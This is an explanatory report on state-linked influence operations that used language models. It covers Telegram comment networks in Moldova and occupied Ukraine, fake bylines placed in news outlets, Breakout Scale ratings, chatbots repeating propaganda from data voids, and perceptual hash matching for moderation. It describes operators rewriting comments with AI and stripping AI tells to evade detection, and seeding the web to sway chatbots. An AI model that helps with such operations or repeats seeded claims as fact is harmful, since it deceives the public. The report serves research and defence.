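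The Romanian also looked like a translation from Russian. One goodnight message switched from formal to informal address halfway through and used a masculine pronoun for "week", which is feminine in Romanian. Several channels posted it with the same mistakes. Another post was apparently meant to have Russian and Romanian versions, but both were in Russian with slightly different wording. DFRLab thinks the operators probably used language models, although ordinary translation software could have made similar errors.

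DFRLab considers Russia the network's probable origin. An analytics service listed the channels' location as Russia. The channels also advertised a website with files on Moldovan politicians and judges, and its domain was registered with a Moscow company. This is good evidence of a Russian connection but doesn't show that the Russian state ran the network. The channels had just over 17,000 subscribers in total, an average of about 440 each, and some people may have followed more than one.

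### Comments in occupied Ukraine

A new Telegram channel has to find subscribers without a home feed where people might come across it. An operator can avoid this problem by commenting on existing channels. *Digital occupation* (2025), a study by DFRLab and OpenMinds, a company that works for governments including Ukraine's, examines such comments in channels for Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. Residents there have little access to Ukrainian media because Russia has blocked Ukrainian television and forced them onto Russian telecom providers, so they need a virtual private network (VPN) to reach many Ukrainian websites.

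The researchers began with 110 channels and 2.9 million comments from January 2024 to April 2025. They looked for accounts that posted unusually often or repeated the same comments, especially comments that other accounts had also posted, and found 3,634. They then searched for these accounts in an archive of 4,500 other channels and identified 144 more channels connected with occupied areas. The accounts had left 316,790 comments across all the occupied-territory channels.

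Other signs supported the selection. Many usernames were random strings of letters, and some accounts changed from a woman's name to a man's while keeping the same username. Their comments averaged 120 characters, longer than those of ordinary users. Posting times did not distinguish the accounts from real people, who were active at the same hours.

The method can find only accounts that post a lot or repeat themselves. It would miss an operator whose accounts each write a few original comments a week, and it could wrongly flag a real person who comments unusually often. The study doesn't estimate how often either error occurs. It also doesn't identify an operator, so the case that Russia directed the accounts rests on what they posted and whom the posts benefited.

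About a third of the comments (106,598) were unique. The researchers believe the operators used language models to turn one message into many versions, because the comments often had correct grammar but absurd meanings. Some ended up criticizing Russia. dev.ua's *Russian bot farms use AI to pretend to be humans* reports that accounts blamed Sandu for bad weather. Other comments were copies, including a warning about a third world war that accounts posted 103 times.

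The accounts criticised Zelensky and the Ukrainian leadership in 48,044 comments, nearly one in six. They also wrote about local services, with 9,591 comments on restoring the water supply and 9,226 on roads and transport. The share of comments praising Russia was almost twice as high in these channels as elsewhere. One group of accounts, which appeared in spring 2024, worked mainly in the occupied areas and focused on praising Russia.

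DFRLab describes the aim as manufacturing consensus, a term from the propaganda researcher Samuel Woolley. A resident who sees many neighbours praising the new water pipes may decide not to complain, even if the resident doesn't believe the praise. The study found five such accounts among the six commenters under one post in a channel for the city of Enerhodar. It didn't measure whether readers changed their minds or kept quiet.

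### How quickly the accounts came back

Telegram deleted many of these accounts, but the operators replaced them. Between 8 and 10 April 2024, 208 accounts stopped posting and at least 110 new ones appeared. On 3 September another 124 stopped, and 159 new ones started within three days. The Cambridge researchers found that a Telegram verification code cost $0.89 on average, so codes for 159 replacements would have cost about $140.

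Deletion also often came too late. One account was active only on 11 May 2024, from 9:49 a.m. to 11:47 p.m., and posted 1,391 comments in 65 channels and chats, one every 36 seconds. It replied to other people's messages and covered 40 of the 69 themes the researchers identified. Even after Telegram deletes an account, its comments stay up unless an administrator removes them.

The total of 316,790 is probably too low, since administrators had time to delete comments before the researchers collected them. Kireev, Mykhno and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *A Telegram Dataset of Propaganda and its Moderation* by collecting messages as they appeared and again later. Any message missing from the second collection had been deleted, so their data can show how much moderators remove.

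### Compared with Bad Grammar

In May 2024, OpenAI had exposed a similar but much smaller operation, which its report *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) calls Bad Grammar because of its ungrammatical English. People from Russia used ChatGPT to debug a program for posting on Telegram and to write replies to particular posts. At least a dozen Telegram accounts published these replies, some of which were refusals from ChatGPT that the operators had posted by mistake.

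Some of the Russian accounts posing as Americans took opposite sides in American politics under the same post. They often commented on a channel that claimed to belong to a conservative American veteran but, according to Meta, came from Iran. Few of their comments got any likes or replies.

| | Bad Grammar | Accounts in occupied Ukraine | Rybar-linked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2024 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
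| Telegram accounts | At least 12 | 3,634 | No total given |
| Where they posted | Under posts in a few political channels | Under posts in local and Russian channels | In their own channels and on X |
| Mistakes | Refusals, bad English | Nonsense, accidental criticism of Russia | None reported |
| Breakout Scale | One | Not rated | Top of Three |

Better AI explains only part of the difference. The accounts in occupied Ukraine were already active in January 2024, months before OpenAI exposed Bad Grammar, and they also made obvious mistakes. But there were far more of them, and they often wrote in local channels, where a few comments could fill the space under a post. Bad Grammar's comments were usually a minority of the replies. Many of the Rybar-linked accounts already had followers, an advantage the other two groups lacked.

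### Finding the commenters

Propaganda accounts post the same wording in different places, which ordinary users rarely do, so the repetition that helped DFRLab can also help administrators. Kireev and colleagues built a detector from a study that, according to Swisstech's *Unmasking Propaganda on Messaging Apps*, covered 13.7 million comments in 13 channels. Using a single message from each account, the detector identified 97.6% of propaganda accounts, compared with about 86% for human moderators.

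The detection rate doesn't show how many real users the detector would wrongly flag, which matters to an administrator who doesn't want to silence subscribers. AI rewriting also makes repeated wording a weaker clue. Kireev and colleagues report that their method still works as propaganda changes, and about two thirds of the comments in occupied Ukraine were not unique. But if operators rewrite every comment, a detector will have to recognise the same message in different wordings.

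### After Russia blocked Telegram

Russia has since made Telegram harder for its own side to use. OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026) reports that the government almost completely blocked access in the first half of April 2026, after restricting it since August 2025. The block probably reaches the occupied areas, since residents there use Russian providers. Early figures from CEPA, a think tank, suggest that pro-government channels lost as much as 40% of their traffic, compared with 12–16% for independent outlets. This is likely because people who read independent news in Russia already had VPNs. The commenters in occupied Ukraine may therefore have lost many of the readers they were meant to influence, but DFRLab's data end a year before the block and can't confirm this.

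## How far posts on small platforms travel

A post in a small Telegram channel reaches a wider audience only if a person or service carries it further. Operators can share it on a large platform themselves, as Spamouflage did when its Facebook accounts shared links to articles planted elsewhere. A well-known person may repeat it, a news site may publish it, or a search engine or chatbot may retrieve it for someone who asks about the subject.

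### Copies and influencers

Copying is the easiest of these routes but usually adds few readers, because the accounts posting the copies have no audience either. In June 2026 OpenAI exposed two campaigns that probably came from China. One criticised American data centres, and the other spread false claims on X that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. CyberScoop found little evidence that either got much attention outside its own network. OpenAI saw no genuine account with a large following repeat the claims about user data.

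One influencer can make up for a small platform's limited reach. When Donald Trump Jr. shared the fake Kid Rock post on Instagram, he had about 185 times as many followers there as all the Russian accounts on Gab, Gettr and similar platforms combined. Such successes seem to be rare. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a more deliberate approach, in which operators invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who was already criticising the United States. The influencer already had an audience and wrote the content, so the operators only had to offer praise.

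### Six posts from one prompt

In the Rybar case, six X posts came from a single ChatGPT prompt. The most-viewed post, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concluded that follower counts were a more likely explanation for the difference than the use of AI.

The same model wrote all six posts from the same instructions, so AI authorship can't explain why one did so much better than another. But the texts differed, and nobody assigned them to accounts at random. An operator with one very popular account might well give it the best comment. The follower counts also date from 26 January 2026, which may be well after the posts appeared.

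If these two accounts were also the most and least followed of the six, both matches would occur by luck alone one time in 30. That is fairly convincing for a small sample, although OpenAI chose which batch to present. The sample can't show how closely views follow audience size. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, but its post had more than 2,600 times as many views. X's recommendations, shares by other users or a better text could each explain the extra views.

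The comparison shows that AI-written text from an established account can reach a very wide audience. It includes no human-written posts, so it doesn't show whether AI text does better or worse than a person's.

### Articles under false names

Some news outlets will publish an article by a stranger, which puts it in front of their existing readers. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed an Iranian operation that used invented journalists to take advantage of this. The operators made up seven authors and published almost 100 articles under their names, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They typed their instructions in Persian and had ChatGPT revise the articles and write the emails offering them to editors (Iran Journal, *Erfundene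 Journalisten*, 2026). A small Florida newspaper ran a column by one of the seven, a supposed freelance writer called Ervin B. Hoskins (Mina, *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, 2026).

OpenAI's total of almost 100 articles includes unreviewed user posts and syndicated copies, so editors probably accepted far fewer. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the authors, and its editors presumably read them first. Daily Kos, a well-known progressive American site, carried Hoskins only in its community section, which is lightly moderated and lets anyone post without prior review. The section's rules forbid users to pretend to be someone else, but the posts were still up when NPR reported on them.

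Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who tracked the Bluesky hijackings, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have had a much harder time writing English that legitimate outlets would print. The Russians behind NAEBC solved the same problem in 2020 by recruiting real bloggers. OpenAI thought the Iranian activity looked like a commercial campaign for hire but couldn't identify who ran it, so the case doesn't show that the Iranian state was involved.

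One of the false names, Michael Harrison, had already surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Small outlets probably don't follow announcements of such cases, and they may not check their authors either. In a Russian case from February 2026, news sites across Africa published articles by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched Norway's research database and the university's library and found no trace of Godsin. The author's photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

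An editor could have made the same searches in a few minutes, but OpenAI found 53 articles under Godsin's name, including at least one in South Africa's Sunday Independent. A Ghanaian site published another of the operation's articles after someone deleted the long dashes, apparently to hide that AI had written it. The deletions garbled some of the text, so it seems nobody at the site read it closely. The operation's own Facebook pages did much worse. One had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none.

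Operators can also use a published article to support their comments elsewhere. A campaign in Argentina defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested there. Its accounts commented under Rolling Stone Argentina's photographs of musicians, complaining about the magazine's coverage of Rudnev and referring to an article that seemed to refute it. A Russian-speaking member of the operation had edited that article with ChatGPT the day before it appeared on several news sites. A for-hire group in Pakistan did some of the work, and OpenAI did not name a government behind the campaign.

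### A forged email to schools

The operation that OpenAI considers the widest-reaching began in May 2026, when Russian operators, according to their own internal reports, emailed schools in Lima in the name of the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported on one such event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested refusing entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

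These operators also ran the fake Social Research Center in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated this one Category Five, the first operation it has disrupted at that level. The press stories exist, but the evidence that a forged email started them comes mainly from the operators, who also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

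AI and small platforms seem to have played little part in this success. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use its models to create campaign material. The forgery needed a plausible sender and a subject that already divided Poles and Ukrainians. Reporters and a politician then spread the story for their own reasons.

### Ratings and the routes behind them

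OpenAI and Anthropic published at least 14 Breakout Scale ratings in 2026. OpenAI rated the Iranian articles and the Iranian comments separately.

| Operation | Rated by | Category | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in Latin America | OpenAI | Five | Forged email, press reports, a politician's response |
| Iranian articles under false names | OpenAI | Four | Small and medium-sized news outlets |
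| Russian campaign in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Four | Local radio and news outlets |
| Russian articles about Africa | OpenAI | Low Four | African news sites |
| Defence of Rudnev in Argentina | OpenAI | Low Four | Regional news sites |
| Rybar-linked posts | OpenAI | Top of Three | X and Telegram accounts with many followers |
| Bangladeshi news videos | Anthropic | Three | Its own channels on three video and social platforms |
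| International Burke Institute | OpenAI | Low Three | Its own accounts and Telegram channels |
| French agency's invented news sites | Anthropic | Two | Its own sites and X accounts |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Anthropic | Two | Conversations with the activist's contacts |
| Chinese posts against US data centres | OpenAI | Two | Fake accounts on several platforms |
| Iranian comments | OpenAI | Two | Batches of social media comments |
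| Chinese claims about ChatGPT users' data | OpenAI | One | Fake accounts on X |
| Kenyan posts on electricity prices | Anthropic | One | One person's batches of posts |

All five operations rated Four or higher reached that rating through news outlets or a radio station, and none of the others did. OpenAI also finds that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed over two and a half years, those that place material in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

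The ratings are weak evidence for this, however, because the scale defines Category Four as a breakout into mainstream media. An operation can therefore rate a Four for one little-read article in a regional newspaper, while one with a huge following stays at Three until an outlet picks it up.

Audience figures are a better test of reach, and they don't always match the ratings. The Rudnev campaign was rated higher than Rybar, but its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and most of their posts got fewer than ten reactions. Rybar's main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, so it reached many more people unless the Argentine articles were unusually popular. News coverage may still matter more for some purposes, because a politician is more likely to respond to a press report than to an anonymous post.

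State broadcasters give campaigns a ready audience, but the evidence on its size is also mixed. RT's stream on Rumble drew a large audience, though many of the viewers probably came through RT's own website. The one Telegram post that Anthropic matched to the former Sputnik Moldova editor had few views.

None of the first five operations OpenAI exposed, in May 2024, rated higher than a Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). In 2026, four of the operations OpenAI exposed rated at least a Four. Operators may have become better at getting into the news, but OpenAI may also have become better at finding such operations or tracing their articles.

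### Chatbots that repeat propaganda

A chatbot can pick up propaganda from its training data or from the web searches it runs to answer questions. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for deliberately seeding the web with material for AI models. IFTAS suspects this is the purpose of the accounts that spread articles from the Pravda network.

A 2025 study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review concluded that chatbots repeat Kremlin claims more because of gaps in coverage than because of deliberate seeding. On this view, when reliable outlets have written nothing about a subject, a chatbot finds little besides the Kremlin claim. Researchers call such a gap a data void.

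The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) seems at first to show a much more serious problem. The British non-profit picked subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover, then asked two models about them.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about contested or false claims | 128 | 128 |
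| Repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of the answers that repeated it: flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Of the answers that repeated it: presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| **Presented it as true, as a share of all 128** | **about 20%** | **about 34%** |

The figure of about 70% therefore includes answers that repeat a claim to warn about it, so the last row is a better measure of how often a model misled the user. In one question, the researchers asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it hadn't. Mistral's model answered yes, without caveat. Claude attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. When the researchers asked Mistral's model eight times, its answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. Testing each question only once can therefore give a misleading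 result.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Global Disinformation Index also blames data voids, but it stresses that hostile states can create and exploit them. It asked chatbots only about subjects with data voids, so its results don't show how often they repeat propaganda in ordinary use. If one question in 1,000 concerned a data void, and a fifth of the answers to those questions presented a false claim as true, chatbots would mislead users this way once in 5,000 answers. Nobody knows the real share of such questions, and it is probably higher for people who follow the war in Ukraine closely.

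The Volnoye example fits the explanation that gaps are to blame. Claude found the claim in reports by Sputnik and the state news agency TASS, which quoted the defence ministry openly, so Russia needed no hidden network to put it there. The researchers also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of the 34.

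If the excluded sites had caused the false answers, agreement should have fallen. The researchers consider the sample too small to show a difference, and other sites may have copied the claims. Researchers could detect seeding more easily over time, by checking whether chatbots begin to repeat a claim after the Pravda network has published it many times while mainstream coverage stays the same.

Other tests confirm that chatbots' results depend heavily on the questions they are asked. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots debunked most of the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Fact-checkers have often covered false stories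 that spread widely, so a chatbot that searches for one can probably find a correction. It is less likely to find a correction for a false story about an obscure village.

Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, looked in chatbot answers for traces of fake videos in which the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth criticised the Armenian prime minister. They asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally renowned artists had criticised him, and 11 of 24 answers were yes. It is uncertain whether the videos influenced these answers. Claude, for instance, named another musician, Serj Tankian, but the journalists could find no such criticism by him. Claude may have generated an answer to a broad question without drawing on the videos.

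The language of a question also matters. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026) found Russian state or state-linked media in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian, but for none of the matching English ones. This suggests that testing only in English may understate the problem for people who ask in Russian, though it doesn't prove that a model read or used those sources.

### What engagement counts leave out

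CyberScoop calls engagement by outsiders an imperfect but important sign of an operation's impact. It is a good measure for a campaign that wants to persuade voters, but much less useful when the audience is one person. In August 2023 an X account named "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" posted an obituary of Jie Lijian, a living dissident whose death Chinese operators had faked. OpenAI couldn't tie the account to a particular operation, but if the aim was to frighten Jie or Jie's family, the post needed only a few readers.

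Some operations try to reduce other people's reach. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement referred to more than 100 tactics, including flooding critics' conversations with irrelevant posts, hacking their livestreams and stirring up quarrels among dissidents. When these tactics work, the target posts less or reaches fewer people, even if the operators' own posts get no likes. To measure this, investigators have to talk to the targets and look at their accounts.

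Investigators also usually count only posts that are still online, which leaves out posts from the accounts that platforms reportedly removed early in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. Removed posts may include some of the more successful ones, because posts that spread quickly are more likely to attract moderators' attention. Platforms could show whether this is so by publishing view counts for the posts they remove.

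AI companies detect only some influence campaigns. OpenAI learned of the Latin American operation because the operation's staff used ChatGPT for their paperwork, a shortcut that, according to Linvill, helped get them caught. The table of ratings would omit an operation that used an open-weight model for the same work, or one that used ChatGPT and went unnoticed. The table therefore can't show what share of all campaigns reaches the news, and it is unclear whether the missing campaigns did better or worse than the listed ones.

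Low reach can also be temporary. OpenAI considered the Burke Institute important mainly for what its operators had built, which included the website, its index and a dozen Telegram channels on German, American, French, Polish and Turkish affairs. The channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the institute also claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. Few people saw the posts promoting the institute, but its operators could use the same channels and borrowed names for another campaign.

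## Matching known content with shared hashes

Operators reuse pictures and videos as well as channels. A platform that has identified a forged video can help others find copies by sharing the video's hash, a short code that a program computes from the file. Other platforms compute a hash for every new upload and compare it with the shared hashes. The platforms don't have to exchange the video or any data about who posted it.

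### Exact and perceptual hashes

An exact hash, such as SHA-256, identifies one file. Changing a single bit produces a completely different hash, according to Cole's *Similarity at scale* (2026), so a match is practically proof that two files are identical. But platforms often compress what users upload, so a video downloaded from X and reposted on Telegram may have a different exact hash.

Perceptual hashes solve this by giving similar pictures similar codes. One of the most widely used is PDQ, which Meta, then called Facebook, released for anyone to use in Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). The documentation of one version on pkg.go.dev lists the steps:

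1. Shrink the image to at most 512 × 512 pixels and convert it to shades of grey.
2. Blur it and reduce it to 64 × 64.
3. Describe the result as a sum of wave patterns (a discrete cosine transform), and keep the 256 numbers that measure the broadest patterns of light and dark.
4. Find the median of these numbers, then write 1 for each number above it and 0 for each number below.

The result is a string of 256 bits. To compare two images, a program counts the positions where their strings differ, and PDQ's documentation recommends treating 31 or fewer differences as a match.

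Suppose a platform shares a meme's hash, which begins 1011 0010 0110 1001. Someone saves the meme, compresses it and posts it on a second platform, and the copy's hash begins 1011 0110 0110 1000. The two strings differ in the sixth and sixteenth positions. If the remaining 240 bits contain ten more differences, the hashes differ in 12 of 256 bits, or about 5%, and the second platform treats the copy as a match.

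For two unrelated pictures, each bit is roughly a coin toss, so about half of the 256 bits will differ:

256 × ½ = 128, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8.

A total of 31 is twelve standard deviations below this average, so coin tosses would almost never produce a match. Cole's comparison of one picture with five others shows the same gap.

| Compared with the original | Bits that differ | Match? |
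|---|---|---|
| Compressed to 20% of the file size | 2 | Yes |
| Made 75% smaller | 10 | Yes |
| Noise added to 40% of the pixels | 14 | Yes |
| Ten pixels cropped | 18 | Yes |
| A different picture | 120 | No |

All the differences are even numbers. Because step 4 divides the numbers at their median, a hash normally has 128 ones and 128 zeros. If a copy gains a one in one position, it must lose a one in another, so differences come in pairs. Some sources give the threshold as 30 and others as 31, but the two are equivalent because the differences are even.

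Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian child abuse investigations. When they converted images to another file format, 99.96% of the copies had hashes within 30 bits of the original's. PDQ did worse when they made heavier changes to the picture itself.

### Why unrelated pictures sometimes match

Unrelated pictures get similar hashes more often than chance would predict, because many pictures have the same layout. *MONET* (2026) used a simpler 64-bit hash to remove duplicates from a large image collection and found groups of unrelated pictures whose hashes differed by only one bit. One group showed small objects on plain backgrounds, including a bee, a motocross rider and a coffee mug. PDQ hashes have four times as many bits, and PDQ also gives each image a quality score so that platforms can ignore pictures with too little detail.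 The problem still matters for propaganda, because a lot of it consists of a few words on a plain background.

The number of false matches also grows with the length of the list. If a service checks U uploads a day against N listed items, and a fraction p of comparisons between unrelated pictures gives a false match, it should expect

U × N × p

false matches a day. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, consider a rate of one in ten million or lower necessary for services with millions of items. At that rate, a small service with 1,000 image uploads a day and a list of 400,000 items would have 40 false matches a day, far too many for a volunteer. The strictness has a cost too. In their tests, the best method recognised 75.5% of altered copies at this rate, and the best one that a company could freely use commercially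 recognised 65%.

However, false matches are rarely spread evenly across a list. In the same tests, most came from near-copies in a catalogue of product photographs. A platform could probably avoid much of the extra work by removing the few listed items that cause most of the false matches.

### Lists that already exist

The oldest hash lists cover child sexual abuse material. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and similar organisations compile the hashes and share them with platforms. A platform that finds a match must report it to NCMEC, which coordinates with the police, according to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024).

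The British equivalent is the Internet Watch Foundation. In 2025 it assessed 451,210 reports, confirmed 311,610 of them and added 317,101 images and videos to its list (Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*). Member companies use the list under licence. The foundation has also developed Image Intercept, a free service that checks uploads for start-ups and growing companies, and began testing it in July 2025 (Internet Watch Foundation's *How We Work With Companies*).

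For terrorist material, the main list belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body with more than 35 member companies. The list covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts at the end of 2024 (GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024*). It accepts both exact and perceptual hashes. Members label what they add and can record that they disagree with another member's label. GIFCT doesn't tell members what to do about a match, so each applies its own rules.

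GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports a record seven new members: Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and 4D Hype. GIFCT also activated its procedure for responding to attacks 14 times that year, twice as often as in 2024.

A small service that wants to use the database has to join and pay annual dues, which depend on its membership tier. GIFCT's *Membership* page sets six conditions:

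- a public rule against terrorist or violent extremist activity
- a way for users to report posts and appeal decisions
- an interest in technical tools such as the database
- regular public reports that include the number of removals
- a public commitment to the UN's principles on business and human rights
- support for civil society groups that challenge extremism

Applicants don't have to meet all six when they apply, and GIFCT's staff help them with the rest. Even so, the process suits companies better than volunteers. Someone who runs a server for 60 friends could write the rule against terrorism in an evening, but regular reports, work with civil society and dues are a lot to ask of them. Only 30% of respondents to IFTAS's survey of volunteer moderators moderated for a registered business. Respondents ranked detection of terrorist content ninth among the tools they wanted, and one suspected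 that services which scan for child abuse images were "a data grab".

Hash-matching software is easier to get than lists of hashes to compare uploads with. Meta publishes PDQ, a video version of it, and a ready-made moderation system that a service can run on rented servers. But a volunteer who installs all of it still needs a list, and nobody seems to offer a shared one for influence operations. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* describes shared databases for child abuse, terrorism and intimate images published without consent. Ofcom considers shared databases for other harmful content feasible in theory but found none.

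A hash list can also unintentionally reveal what the original images looked like. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite research that reconstructed recognisable images from PDQ hashes, although GIFCT states that nobody can recreate the original file from a hash. This is a serious risk for intimate images but hardly matters for propaganda that the operators have published themselves.

### Where matching suits influence content

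Matching works best against a picture or video that many accounts post, whether a person or an AI model made it. The videos with the CNN logo in Matryoshka's campaign against the Democrats are good candidates, and so are the pictures that the suspected Pravda accounts copied from the network's articles to Mastodon and Bluesky. An administrator who sees only one of these accounts would have little reason to suspect it unless it posted a picture that matched a listed one.

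Without such matching, a platform can miss many copies of an image it has already labelled. For *PIXELMOD*, Paudel, Ling and colleagues (2024) searched 19.7 million images for copies of 959 misleading images about the 2020 US election that Twitter had labelled. They found 40,244 tweets that probably deserved the same label, but Twitter had labelled only 2,950 of them. In one example, three tweets contained the same false electoral map, and only one had a warning.

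Matching memes requires care because people often put new words on an old picture. One image in the study called the election a fraud, and a visually similar one showed Fox News projecting a win for Joe Biden. Paudel and colleagues therefore used a second program to read and compare the words in the pictures. This let them accept matches with up to 90 differing bits instead of 32. The share of true copies found rose from 80% to 98%, while the share of matches that were correct stayed at 99%.

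Some images are too generic to be useful on a hash list. Twitter had labelled some tweets for false claims in their text, even though the attached image was just a cartoon frog or another generic picture. Paudel and colleagues had to remove these images by hand because their program would otherwise have flagged everyone who posted them.

The same method can show how far a campaign's pictures have spread. *Characterizing the Use of Images in State-Sponsored Information Warfare Operations* (2019) compared hashes of images that Russian state accounts had posted on Twitter with 160 million hashes from Twitter, Reddit, Gab and 4chan's politics board. About 90,000 of the images appeared at least five times. Thousands concerned the two main American parties, and ordinary users presumably posted many of them. A list of every image the Russian accounts had posted would therefore have flagged a lot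 of ordinary political talk.

### New pictures and similar videos

Hash matching can't find a picture that nobody has listed yet. An image model given the same description twice will normally produce two pictures with different layouts, whose hashes differ by far more than 31 bits. An operator who can generate a new illustration for every account at almost no cost has little reason to reuse one. Matching is therefore mostly useful later, when real users repost one of the pictures. Those reposts matter most for reach, but the people making them have nothing to do with the operation.

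A platform can easily miss similar material, as happened during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. A Facebook page with 161,000 followers, which claimed to be a news source, posted a video of supposed destruction in Haifa. The news agency AFP had identified a very similar TikTok video as AI-generated. Meta applies fact-checkers' ratings automatically only to identical and nearly identical copies, which may be why this version went unlabelled. The post had received more than 700,000 views, and six users had reported it.

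The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, wanted Meta to extend ratings to a broader group of very similar videos. But according to the Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, Meta removed the video only after the Board asked about the accounts behind the page. Meta then found that the accounts had broken its rules on false identity and spam, which comparing videos would not have shown, and disabled three of them.

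Invisible watermarks could help with new pictures. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect, and since 2 December 2026 this has also applied to older systems. But a watermark shows only that AI made the picture, and an operator who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, detectors for one family of watermarks also wrongly reported a mark in 6% to 15% of unmarked images.

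### Matching text by meaning

Reworded text defeats hashes as new pictures do. Consider three invented comments on the Kenyan electricity price:

- A: "Thank you, Minister Wandayi, for stopping the price rise."
- B: "Our power bills stayed down because Opiyo stepped in."
- C: "Minister Wandayi should have stopped the price rise a year ago."

A and B make the same point, even though A and C have more words in common. Programs detect this with text embeddings. A language model converts each comment into a long list of numbers (768 in one model that Paudel and colleagues tried), and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with the same formula that researchers used to compare the links accounts shared before the 2024 US election. A score near 1 means the texts are very similar. A moderator who has found one comment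 from a campaign can search for others that score above, say, 0.9 against it.

Such a search would also find sincere supporters. Suppose people post 100,000 comments about electricity prices, of which the campaign wrote 500 and real admirers of the minister wrote 10,000. If the search finds 90% of both groups' comments, it returns 450 from the campaign and 9,000 from admirers, so fewer than one in 20 results comes from the campaign. These numbers are invented, but a better language model wouldn't change the proportion much, because both groups express the same opinion. If the campaign has copied the admirers' arguments well, even a careful human reader can't tell the two groups' comments apart.

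Paudel and colleagues found a similar problem with pictures. One model that compared images by their general content found 96% of the true copies, but only 44% of its matches were correct. It tended to treat any two pictures of Donald Trump as similar.

Matching by meaning is more useful when moderators need to know whether a claim is false, since that doesn't depend on who posted it. Meta uses it outside the United States to help fact-checkers. According to *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025), Meta's software automatically labels near-exact copies of a rated video. When other posts may make the same claim, the software shows them to fact-checkers instead of labeling them automatically. To identify an influence operation, a moderator would also need evidence about the accounts, such as who created them and when they post.

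### The objection from lawful speech

The existing lists work partly because a moderator can learn a lot from a match. Influence operations are harder to identify this way because their defining feature is a hidden operator, and a hash contains no information about who posts the file.

| | Child abuse material | Terrorist material (GIFCT) | Influence content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for listing | What the image shows | Who produced it, and what it shows or promotes | Who is secretly behind it |
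| When someone else posts it | Still illegal | Sometimes legitimate, as in news reports | Usually lawful |

If a Russian operator copies an American's cartoon about a Senate candidate for an influence operation, a shared hash list that includes the cartoon would flag both of them, even though the American isn't part of the operation.

Meta has made a similar mistake in a case that involved no foreign operation. In 2020 a Colombian user posted a cartoon that altered the national police crest to show officers beating someone on the ground. A reviewer wrongly judged that the cartoon broke Meta's rules, and Meta added it to an internal list of banned images. Its software then removed copies across the platform, including this user's post, which had been up for 16 months. According to the Oversight Board's full decision, 215 users appealed against such removals and 210 of them won, but the cartoon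 stayed on the list until the case reached the Board.

Meta could see all 215 appeals and still didn't act on them. If several companies shared a list, appeals would be scattered among them, and a company that restored the cartoon for its own users might never tell the others. GIFCT's system for recording disagreement could partly solve this, but only if members use it. The Oversight Board recommended that frequent successful appeals trigger a new review of the listed item. Meta replied that it was building ways to flag such items and testing a tool that uses appeals to find patterns of error.

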